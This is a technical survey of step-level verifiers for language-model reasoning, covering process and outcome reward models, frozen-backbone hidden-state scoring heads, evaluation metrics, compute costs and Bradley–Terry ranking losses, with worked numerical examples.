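# Step-level verifiers for language model reasoning built on frozen backbones and ranking losses

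## What a step-level verifier does and what it learns from

A step-level verifier is a machine-learning model that reads a language model's written reasoning and scores each step. Language models solve mathematics problems and write programs by first writing out intermediate reasoning, and one wrong step can invalidate the steps after it. A program can use the scores to choose among several attempts or to abandon an attempt early. Most step-level verifiers are language models retrained to score steps. Other designs save compute by leaving a pretrained model unchanged and training only a small scoring network that takes the model's internal states as input. The training loss often requires only that better reasoning score higher than worse reasoning.

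Take a shop that sells pens at $3 each and takes $2 off any order of more than five. What do six pens cost? A language model writes:

1. Six pens at $3 each come to 6 × 3 = 18 dollars.
2. Six is more than five, so the discount applies.
3. 18 − 2 = 14.
4. The pens cost $14.

The right answer is $16. A verifier that scores the whole attempt returns one low number, perhaps 0.1, which doesn't show which line is wrong. A verifier that scores each step might return 0.97, 0.95, 0.08 and 0.05. The drop at line 3 locates the bad subtraction, so a program could discard lines 3 and 4 and sample again after line 2.

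The language model that wrote these lines is the *generator*. Everything it writes in one attempt is a *trace*, and each segment of the trace (here a line) is a *step*. The problem plus the trace up to a given step is a *prefix*. A verifier uses a pretrained network, the *backbone*, to convert text into numbers. The backbone computes a vector, the *hidden state*, for each token (a word or part of one) at each layer. A small *scoring head* maps hidden states to a single number. The backbone is *frozen* if training doesn't change its weights. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is trained to give one score to a finished trace, and a *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where such scores can serve as the training signal.

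### How the idea developed

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 traces for each training problem, labelled each only by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a language model with a small scalar head to predict that label after every token. At test time they sampled 100 traces per problem and kept the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Verifiers that scored after every token improved more slowly at first than those that scored only at the end, but eventually did better. The team suggested this may be because scoring every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout and not just memorise the answer.

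Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind then compared the two kinds of supervision directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and let each verifier guide the choice among 96 traces. Final-answer error rates were nearly the same, at 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Oddly, the ORM's scores agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers guessed that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside math word problems.

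Step labels did better than outcome labels on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels on traces for competition problems from the MATH dataset and trained a PRM from GPT-4. Choosing among 1,860 traces per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, more than either an ORM or a majority vote. Because the PRM and ORM had different training sets, the team repeated the comparison at small scale on identical traces, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them, and step labels won again. They attributed the earlier tie between the two kinds of labels to the small number of step labels used.

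Later that year, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labels with estimates of each step's quality, obtained by sampling continuations from that step. With 256 traces per problem from a 70-billion-parameter generator, their PRM reached 44.5% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. All of these systems retrained the backbone and used pointwise losses, which compare each score with its own label, so their results are evidence about step scores in general but provide little evidence about frozen backbones or ranking losses.

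### Three things a step score can mean

A low score on line 3 could mean that the line is invalid in itself, that a correct answer is now out of reach, or that this particular trace will end wrongly. These are different claims. Suppose someone samples ten continuations from each prefix of the pen trace, and after line 3 four of the ten recheck the subtraction and arrive at 16. The invented counts might look like this:

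| Step | Valid in itself? | Continuations that end correctly | This trace's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 3 = 18 | yes | 9 of 10 | wrong |
| 2. The discount applies | yes | 9 of 10 | wrong |
| 3. 18 − 2 = 14 | no | 4 of 10 | wrong |
| 4. The pens cost $14 | no | 0 of 10 | wrong |

Line 1 is valid and the correct answer is easy to reach from it, but the trace it belongs to fails. The correct answer is also still reachable after line 3, even though that line is invalid. A trace can also reach the correct answer despite containing bad steps. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a trace states that there are two days in a day but still gets the right number of face masks.

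The middle column estimates the *continuation value*, the probability that the generator reaches a correct answer from a given prefix. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses this value to sort failures. Some wrong traces, which the team calls near misses, stay recoverable at every prefix they tested. In others, a single step makes recovery very unlikely. For example, a trace may set up a sound approach, make a sign error and then develop the wrong branch. Its continuation value is high before the sign error and near zero afterwards.

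Training on final answers teaches a verifier reachability, and teaches it validity only to the extent that the two are correlated. Write $s_t$ for the prefix at step $t$ and $Y$ for the final label, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A verifier trained to predict $Y$ from the prefix does best by outputting $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_t]$, which is the continuation value. Line 1 of the failed trace carries the label 0, but the best prediction there is about 0.9 because many traces pass through similar prefixes and most of them succeed. As Subhnil and colleagues point out, this holds for a verifier that reads hidden states only if those states keep all the information in the prefix that bears on the outcome.

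Papers use the term "PRM" in two senses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats a PRM as a judge of step correctness and notes that other work treats it as an estimate of future success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality in the second sense. Uesato and colleagues combined the two in their labelling instructions, which defined a "major mistake" as a step that stated something incorrect or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right solution.

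It is unclear how to label a step that follows from the previous one but is false, like line 4. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labelling prefixes of the solution, which stay wrong once they contain an error. Lightman and colleagues did not train on any steps after the first wrong one. Steps that are true but unjustified are also hard to label. *LeanPRM* (2026), which takes its labels from the proof-checking program Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common benchmark for finding the first faulty step, is more lenient and ignores a missing justification unless the gap makes the solution invalid. The LeanPRM team suspects that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on the benchmark, but has not tested this.

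### Where the labels come from

Final answers are the easiest source of labels to get, since they only require generating the traces and running a script that compares each answer with a key. The labels don't locate errors, and they mark a trace as correct even when flawed steps happen to reach the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* still trains a PRM on them by learning how to distribute the blame for a wrong answer among the steps.

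Human step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 traces, after discarding about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues had labellers rate each step positive, negative or neutral, and accepted only people whose labels matched the researchers' on at least 75% of a screening set. To use labelling time well, they mostly showed labellers wrong traces that their current PRM rated highly. They estimated from small-scale experiments that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

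Steps can be labelled by computation instead of by hand, using rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a prefix. The Math-Shepherd team drew eight per step. Their "soft" label is the share of rollouts that end correctly, and their "hard" label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. On 160 steps that they also marked by hand, hard labels from four rollouts were right 86% of the time. Some of the errors were faulty steps from which a rollout still reached the correct answer. At eight rollouts per step, an eleven-step trace needs 88 extra continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this computation by using binary search to find the first error. For eleven steps, it tests about four prefixes, assuming that if the correct answer can't be reached from one prefix,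 it can't be reached from any later one.

The remaining option is to ask another language model to judge each step. This needs no continuations, but the judge's mistakes end up in the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers question answering with document retrieval rather than mathematics, reports that its researchers re-marked 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on three of these sources, using a pointwise loss. They tested how well each version found the first faulty step on ProcessBench and how often it picked a correct answer from eight candidates. The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless traces.

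| Label source | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy choosing among 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, roughly as one would expect if verifiers learn validity from human marks and reachability from rollouts. The result for choosing answers deserves less weight, because the gap there is one point, compared with 16 points for finding errors, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three.

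### How the scores are used

The simplest use of a verifier is *best-of-N*, which samples N traces, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. More samples do not always help. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 traces per problem and then fell, as the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

*Beam search* applies the scores before a trace is finished. It keeps a few prefixes, samples several next steps for each, scores the extended prefixes and keeps the best few. Uesato and colleagues used beam search with one prefix and 96 candidates per step to produce training data for the generator. When they selected step by step at test time, final-answer error was one to two points higher than when they ranked finished traces. *Pruning* stops a trace once its score falls too low, which saves the remaining tokens. A score can also be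 a *training reward*. The Math-Shepherd team rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator at the end of every step and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%. A single ORM reward at the end of the trace raised it to 81.8%.

Best-of-N and beam search only need a verifier to rank candidates for the same problem correctly. Pruning at a fixed threshold needs scores that are comparable across problems, and a training reward also depends on the size of the scores. This distinction matters when the loss trains the verifier only to order candidates.

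A PRM returns a list of numbers, so ranking whole traces requires some way of combining them. The usual choices are the minimum, the product and the last score, and they can disagree completely:

| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.54** | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70, 0.70, 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.48 | **0.98** |

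The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is valid. The product is lower for longer traces. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, and twelve give 0.54. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the rules in their tests, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

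Multiplying the scores is a mistake if they are continuation values, because each score already accounts for the steps before it. If a trace has a 60% chance of success after each of three steps, its overall chance is 60%, not 22%. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum did better with human and judge labels. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) found that with soft rollout labels, the maximum step score beat the minimum on GSM8K, 54.7% to 51.2% for one model, but with hard labels the minimum did better, 52.4% to 50.2%.

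### Measuring a verifier

Accuracy in best-of-N depends on the generator and on N, so researchers also measure the ranking directly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct item outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Within-problem AUROC* compares only traces for the same problem. If problem $q$ has correct traces $C_q$ and wrong traces $W_q$ with scores $s$, then

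$$A_q=\frac{1}{|C_q|\,|W_q|}\sum_{i\in C_q}\sum_{j\in W_q}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right),$$

and the measure is the average of $A_q$ over all problems that have at least one trace of each kind. Some work, such as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), instead computes it over the same-problem pairs.

Pooling traces from all problems can give a very different AUROC from comparing traces within each problem. Suppose an easy problem has nine correct traces scored 0.8 and one wrong trace scored 0.9, while a hard problem has one correct trace scored 0.1 and nine wrong ones scored 0.2. Within-problem AUROC is 0 because every wrong trace outscores every correct trace on the same problem. Pooled AUROC is 0.81 because traces on the easy problem score higher and are mostly correct. Real signals show a milder version of this. For one measure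 of a model's certainty, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.799 pooled and 0.583 for pairs from the same question; about 99% of the pooled pairs compared different questions. Best-of-N and weighted voting never compare traces from different problems, which is why *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) averages over problems.

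When the task is to find rare faulty steps, *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is often more informative. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the verifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a step raises recall and usually lowers precision, and PR-AUC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. Its chance level is the share of positive items, not 0.5, so a PR-AUC value is hard to interpret unless you know which class counts as positive. Labellers marked 73.1% of the steps in the dataset of Lightman and colleagues as correct, so random scores on this dataset would get a PR-AUC of about 0.73 for detecting correct steps and about 0.27 for detecting the rest.

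## How a score is read from a frozen model

To score a trace, a verifier with a frozen backbone splits it into steps, picks token positions and layers, collects the hidden states at those places, projects them to a smaller size, combines them and outputs a number. Only the projection and the stages after it contain trained weights. Suppose the generator in the pen problem is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose hidden states each contain 2,048 numbers. A verifier that takes one state at the end of each of the four lines collects four vectors, or 8,192 numbers. The scoring head turns these into four scores, one per line, or into a single score for the trace.

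### Choosing steps, tokens and layers

Most systems use formatting to find the steps. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, end a step at a blank line, at a full stop followed by a line break, or at a colon followed by a blank line. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, use only blank lines in their system, STEP. The four lines of the pen trace are separated by single line breaks, so they count as four steps under HSRM's rule but as one under STEP's.

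*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) controls the format by prompting the generator to write each step on its own line. Models that think at length before answering don't follow formatting instructions while thinking, so for them *ReProbe* counts each sentence as a step. The number of steps still depends on the generator. On 200 MATH problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 6 steps per trace and Phi-4 wrote between 11 and 12.

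Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* that step boundaries are subjective and hard to define. Their system, SWIFT, therefore computes a value for every token rather than for every step.

The next choice is which tokens to use. A left-to-right language model computes the state at each token from that token and everything before it, so the state at the end of line 3 can carry information about the problem and all three lines. This is why STEP and HSRM take just one vector per step. HSRM takes it from the last token before the boundary, and STEP takes it from the token that contains the line breaks.

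ReProbe uses features from every token in the step. To find which tokens matter most, Ni and colleagues replaced one token's features at a time with the average over the whole generation and measured how much the score changed. The last token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps and the first token in 12.5%. The last token is therefore a sensible one to read, but in most steps another token affected the score more, and a verifier that reads only the last state gets that token's information only if the model has carried it forward.

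Each token has a hidden state at every layer. STEP and HSRM use the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. SWIFT and ReProbe use every layer, which makes the input much larger. ReProbe also has a version that uses no hidden states. Its inputs are the attention weights on the five preceding tokens, which measure how strongly the model draws on each one, and the model's raw scores for the most likely next tokens.

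### Storing the states

A frozen backbone always computes the same states for the same trace, so it needs to run only once per trace. Li and Zhu sampled 64 traces for each training problem, stored the states at the step boundaries with two bytes per number, and trained the head on the stored vectors without calling the generator again. A fine-tuned verifier has to recompute its states during training because every update to its weights changes them.

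The storage needed depends on the choices above. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so storing the last-layer states at ten step boundaries takes 82 kilobytes per trace. Storing the embedding and all 32 layers at each of 200 tokens takes 54 megabytes per trace. For the 32,000 traces in HSRM's GSM8K training pool, the totals would be 2.6 gigabytes and 1.7 terabytes.

During inference, the head can run alongside the generator and discard each state after scoring it. Liang and colleagues built STEP into vLLM, a common program for serving language models, where the scorer runs in the same process and on the same GPU as the generator. Whenever the generator produces a blank line, the scorer computes one number and sends only that to the scheduler, which decides which traces to stop.

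Training a head on fixed states takes little compute. ReProbe took about 4 GPU-hours on 32,000 traces with hidden states as inputs. The version with attention weights took about 32 GPU-hours, because recording those weights prevents the use of the fastest attention software. Labels can cost more than the computation. Ni and colleagues give the cost of labelling their training traces as about $200 in one passage and more than $2,000 in another.

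### The generator's own states or a second model

SWIFT, STEP, ReProbe and HSRM all use states that the generator already computes while writing, so scoring needs no second pass over the text. *CLUE* (2025) does this without a trained head. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of the model's thinking from those at the end, across all layers, and compares the difference with the averages for earlier correct and incorrect traces.

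To get this saving, whoever runs the verifier needs access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface usually don't provide. Guo and colleagues partly get around this with a version of SWIFT that needs only the model's output scores for tokens, which some closed models expose. The head also works only with the generator it was trained on. Another model's hidden states may have a different width, and even at the same width their numbers mean different things, so Ni and colleagues train a new probe for each model. If the text comes from a person or another model, there are no states to reuse, so the backbone has to process the text once to create them.

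The alternative is to run a separate frozen model over the finished text. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) does this with a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-1B. It feeds the 2,048-number state at the last token to a head with 512 hidden units and about a million trained parameters. It predicts which of two responses people prefer, but ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly.

In *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026) use ModernBERT, a text encoder with 149 million parameters, to process a problem and a candidate solution together. It can score text from any source, and they used it on solutions from four different generators. They also argue that a separate model's judgement doesn't break down when the generator's reasoning is wrong. This seems plausible, because when a generator assigns high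 confidence to a mistake, its hidden states may look much the same as when it is right, whereas a second model has at least a chance of detecting it. However, the second model has to run on every candidate, which adds computation.

A frozen backbone reduces the computation needed for training in either design, but it reduces the computation needed for scoring only when the verifier reuses the generator's states. Running a separate frozen 7-billion-parameter model over a trace takes as much computation as running a fine-tuned one of the same size.

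### Four scoring heads

The simplest of the four heads is SWIFT's, which is linear. For each token $t$ it joins the states from all layers into one long vector. One linear function of this vector gives a reward $r_t$. A second gives a gate, which a sigmoid function maps to a value $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the trace is the average reward weighted by the gates:

$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

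If a trace has three tokens with rewards 2, −1 and −2 and gates 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the numerator is 1.8 − 0.1 − 1.0 = 0.7, the denominator is 1.5, and the score is about 0.47. The second token gets little weight because its gate is only 0.1.

The size of this head follows from the size of its input. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which together with the embedding that feeds the first layer give 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token. Two linear functions of all these numbers need 2 × 33 × 4,096 = 270,336 weights, which matches the 2.7 × 10⁵ parameters that Guo and colleagues list. They train the head to predict whether the final answer is correct, by default with binary cross-entropy, a pointwise loss that penalises a predicted probability for differing from its 0-or-1 label. This training does not require the reward at a token to reflect whether the reasoning there is valid. One could average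 the token rewards within each line of the pen trace, but would need a separate test to find out whether line 3 stands out.

STEP's head scores each step. It is a two-layer perceptron, meaning two layers of weights with a simple nonlinear function between them. If $h_n$ is the last-layer state at the end of step $n$, the score is

$$\hat y_n=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h_n+b_1)+b_2\big),$$

where $W_1$ maps the state to 512 numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, $W_2$ maps the result to one number, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns that into a probability. Almost all the parameters are in $W_1$. For Qwen3-4B, with 2,560 numbers per state, the head has about 1.3 million parameters. For generators with 4,096 and 5,120 numbers per state it has 2.1 million and 2.6 million.

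The head receives one step at a time, and its only information about earlier steps is what the generator has stored in $h_n$. Liang and colleagues label each step with the outcome of its trace, so the head learns mainly to estimate how likely the trace is to succeed. They list the noise in these labels as a limitation.

To compare traces, STEP averages the scores of all steps so far. If the four lines scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the running averages would be 0.90, 0.85, 0.67 and 0.55. Averaging smooths out noise in single scores, but it also makes the average fall more slowly after a sudden error, especially when many good steps came before it.

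ReProbe's scoring head first uses a linear layer to reduce each token's features to 512 numbers. One Transformer layer with 16 attention heads then combines information across the tokens in the step. The scoring head averages the resulting vectors and passes the average through a two-layer classifier to score the step. Ni and colleagues train the scoring head with binary cross-entropy on step labels from a language model, and they give extra weight to incorrect steps because most steps are correct.

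The size of this head is unclear. Ni and colleagues put it at under 10 million parameters, which is plausible for the version that takes attention weights and token scores. The other version takes hidden states from all layers. If it concatenates them, the first linear layer for Qwen3-8B alone needs 36 × 4,096 × 512 weights, or about 75 million. Either the system combines the layers in a way that needs fewer weights, or the figure describes only the smaller version. A later paper, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), puts ReProbe at about 20 million parameters. All these counts are small next to a 7-billion-parameter PRM, but the ratio of "up to 810×" in the ReProbe paper depends on the lowest count.

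HSRM's head also contains a small Transformer, but here the units that interact are whole steps. It projects the state at each step boundary to 256 numbers, passes the sequence through two Transformer layers with four attention heads each, averages the results over all steps, normalises the average and applies a linear function to get one score. Its parameter count can be worked out from these dimensions. Inside each Transformer layer, attention needs four 256 × 256 matrices, and the feed-forward part expands each vector to 1,024 numbers and shrinks it back to 256:

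| Part of the head | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2,048 × 256 + 256 | 524,544 |
| Attention in layer 1 | 4 × (256 × 256 + 256) | 263,168 |
| Feed-forward part of layer 1 | (256 × 1,024 + 1,024) + (1,024 × 256 + 256) | 525,568 |
| Two normalisations in layer 1 | 2 × 512 | 1,024 |
| All of layer 2 | the same as layer 1 | 789,760 |
| Final normalisation and output | 512 + 257 | 769 |
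| Total | | 2,104,833 |

This comes to 2.10 million, close to the 2.12 million that Li and Zhu report for Qwen3-1.7B. Only the projection depends on the generator. For Qwen3-14B, whose states have 5,120 numbers, the same calculation gives 2.9 million, but the paper lists about 3.4 million. That version may therefore differ from the description.

HSRM takes one vector per step but scores the whole trace, because it averages the step vectors into one before the head computes a number. The training loss also compares only finished traces for the same problem. In this respect HSRM is an ORM. One could get a score after each step by running the head on the first line, then on the first two, and so on. But the head was trained only on complete traces, so its scores for unfinished ones may not be meaningful.

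### What a verifier costs to run

A forward pass through a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a PRM with 7.6 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations to process a 200-token trace. HSRM's head has 2.1 million parameters and processes one vector per step, so a ten-step trace takes about 42 million operations, some 70,000 times fewer. The smaller network accounts for a factor of 3,600, and processing ten vectors instead of 200 tokens accounts for a factor of 20. Li and Zhu similarly estimate a difference of roughly five orders of magnitude.

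STEP also adds very little compute. Liang and colleagues say that scoring a step adds less than a millionth to the compute needed to generate it. Their own formula gives two to three millionths for typical values (a generator with 4 to 14 billion parameters and steps of 100 tokens), but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

Measured times show a smaller gap. Ni and colleagues timed several verifiers on 500 MATH traces, excluding the time to generate the traces. ReProbe took 13 or 14 seconds, including feature extraction. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used PRM, took 34 seconds, so ReProbe was about 2.6 times as fast. The slowest verifier took 8 minutes 20 seconds even though it had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the team attributes such oddities to differences in implementation. Their headline range of 2.6 to 25 times as fast therefore partly reflects how well optimised the competing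 code was. ReProbe's advantage should grow on longer traces, because it computes attention only within each step, while a PRM's attention computation grows with the square of the trace length.

These figures also exclude generating the traces, which takes the most computation. An 8-billion-parameter generator needs about 3.2 trillion operations to write 200 tokens, so replacing a 7.6-billion-parameter PRM with a small head removes slightly less than half of the total computation. The proportion of time saved is smaller because the PRM can process all the tokens of a finished trace at once, while the generator must produce them one at a time.

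Memory may matter more. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B takes up about 15 gigabytes, while HSRM's head takes up between 4 and 7 megabytes. When Liang and colleagues generated many long traces in parallel, waiting for GPU memory accounted for about 40% of total time. Putting a 15-gigabyte verifier on the same GPU would leave less room for traces and make the wait longer.

### Adapters and backbones adapted in advance

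Some designs keep the pretrained weights fixed but add a small trained correction called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter for a frozen matrix $W$ consists of two thin trained matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the network uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

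An adapter lets training change the hidden states to suit the verifier's task, but it gives up the main saving, which is reusing the states the generator has already computed. Those states came from $W$, but the verifier needs states from $W+BA$, so it must run the network again. The two models can still share the frozen weights in memory.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Kim et al., 2026) uses such a design in a verifier called DiVR. It scores the output of diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked positions and fill them in gradually, not strictly from left to right. After each block of 32 tokens, DiVR runs the generator's backbone with the adapter switched on, averages the final-layer states over the whole response, including the positions that are still masked, and feeds the average to a two-layer perceptron. The adapter and perceptron together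 are about 1% of the size of the backbone.

Manchingal and colleagues attach five adapters to their frozen encoder, each with its own head, and train each adapter-head pair separately to give correct solutions a better score than wrong ones. The trained part of each pair is about 3% of the size of the encoder. They rank candidates by the average of the five scores and treat disagreement among the scores as a sign of uncertainty. Each adapter changes the encoder's states, so scoring a candidate takes five passes through the encoder, which is small.

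In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was already trained to score whether a step is correct, and adapted a copy to predict whether the generator will go on to reach the right answer. They put adapters in only the last 4 of its 28 layers, for a total of 46.1 million trainable parameters, and trained the copy with binary cross-entropy against the share of ten rollouts that succeeded. The first 24 layers are the same in both models, so one pass through them could in principle serve both scores.

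A backbone can also be adapted before it is frozen. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train adapters in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 95,000 pairs of responses, with the preferred response in each pair marked. They then freeze both the backbone and the adapters. From each of six layers, they take the state at the end of the response and the average state over the answer, which gives 30,720 numbers for the 4B model and 49,152 for the 8B model. Five linear heads turn these numbers into ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, and the final score is the average of the five ratings. For the 4B model, the heads have only about 154,000 parameters in total.

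HSRM's results show what a small head can extract from a generator that nobody trained as a verifier. ProbeRM also freezes its backbone, but only after a first stage of training has shaped the features for ranking responses, so the success of its heads is weak evidence of what an ordinary pretrained model's states contain. The same caution applies to any verifier built on a frozen PRM.

### Which systems have all three properties

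None of the strictly frozen systems described here both scores each step and trains with a ranking loss. STEP and ReProbe score steps but use pointwise losses, while HSRM and the *OR Else* reward model use ranking losses but score whole traces or responses. DiVR comes closest because it gives a score after every block and adds a pairwise ranking term to binary cross-entropy, but it has an adapter in the backbone and needs extra forward passes. Its blocks are 32 tokens long and may begin or end in the middle of a line of reasoning. It is also designed for diffusion models, while most language models generate text from left to right. *LOCKR* (2026), another system for diffusion models, trains a verifier on hidden states with correctness, pairwise and listwise losses, but the verifier scores alternative repairs of an answer rather than individual steps.

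The combination may be rare partly out of habit. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual way to train a reward model on pairs, which applies the loss only to the output at the last token and discards all earlier outputs. Another reason may be that partial traces are hard to match up. A ranking loss needs two comparable items, and while two finished traces for the same problem are easy to compare, the third line of one trace may correspond to the seventh line of another. DiVR avoids this problem by comparing traces after the same number of blocks.

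The architecture allows the missing combination. One could keep STEP's perceptron and running average but train with HSRM's loss, which would push the average score of a correct trace above that of a wrong one. Until someone tests such a system, the only evidence for it comes from systems that have two of the three properties, or all three in a looser sense. The table includes Math-Shepherd, the fully retrained PRM from the previous section, for comparison.

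| System | Source | Frozen backbone | Score for each step | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Liang and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| ReProbe | Ni and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| SWIFT | Guo and colleagues | yes | no, one per trace | no, by default |
| HSRM | Li and Zhu | yes | no, one per trace | yes |
| Preference model on Llama-3.2-1B | *OR Else* | yes | no, one per response | yes |
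| DiVR | Oh and colleagues | yes, plus an adapter | yes, per 32-token block | yes, plus a pointwise loss |
| Predictor of future success | Fadeeva and colleagues | a PRM, plus an adapter | yes | no |
| Five-adapter encoder | Manchingal and colleagues | yes, plus adapters | no, one per solution | yes |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM | Wang and colleagues | adapted, then frozen | no, five ratings per response | only when adapting the backbone |
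| Math-Shepherd | Peiyi Wang and colleagues | no | yes | no |

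## What ranking losses ask of a score

A pointwise loss gives each score its own target, regardless of how other traces for the same problem score. A ranking loss depends only on the gap between the scores of a better and a worse item, so it leaves part of each score undetermined. What a verifier learns about a single step depends on which items are compared during training.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

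Most ranking losses for verifiers come from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which is also the usual basis for reward models trained on human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss in a few lines. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A network can output any real number $s$, so let $p=e^s$. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ gives

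$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

Training maximises the probability of the comparisons in the data. For one pair, that means minimising

$$-\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

This loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It approaches zero as the score of item $i$ rises above that of item $j$, and grows almost linearly with the gap when item $j$ scores higher.

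In preference data, a person picks the winner of each pair. For reasoning, a correct trace counts as the winner over any wrong trace for the same problem. If a problem has correct traces $C$ and wrong traces $W$, HSRM's loss averages over all such pairs:

$$L=\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in W}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

Li and Zhu call this loss "tie-safe" because it never compares two correct traces or two wrong ones. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss with the sign reversed. Their verifier, EORM, is a text encoder that they train in full. It outputs one "energy" per trace, which should be low for correct traces.

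Take two correct traces scored 1.2 and 0.3 and two wrong ones scored 0.5 and −0.4:

| Correct | Wrong | Difference | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.184 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |

The losses sum to 1.788, a mean of about 0.447. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.75. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes each pair's scores apart, and the push is strongest for the misordered pair. Fixing that pair would improve the ranking, but best-of-N uses only the top-scoring trace. It would already pick the trace that scores 1.2, so the answer wouldn't change.

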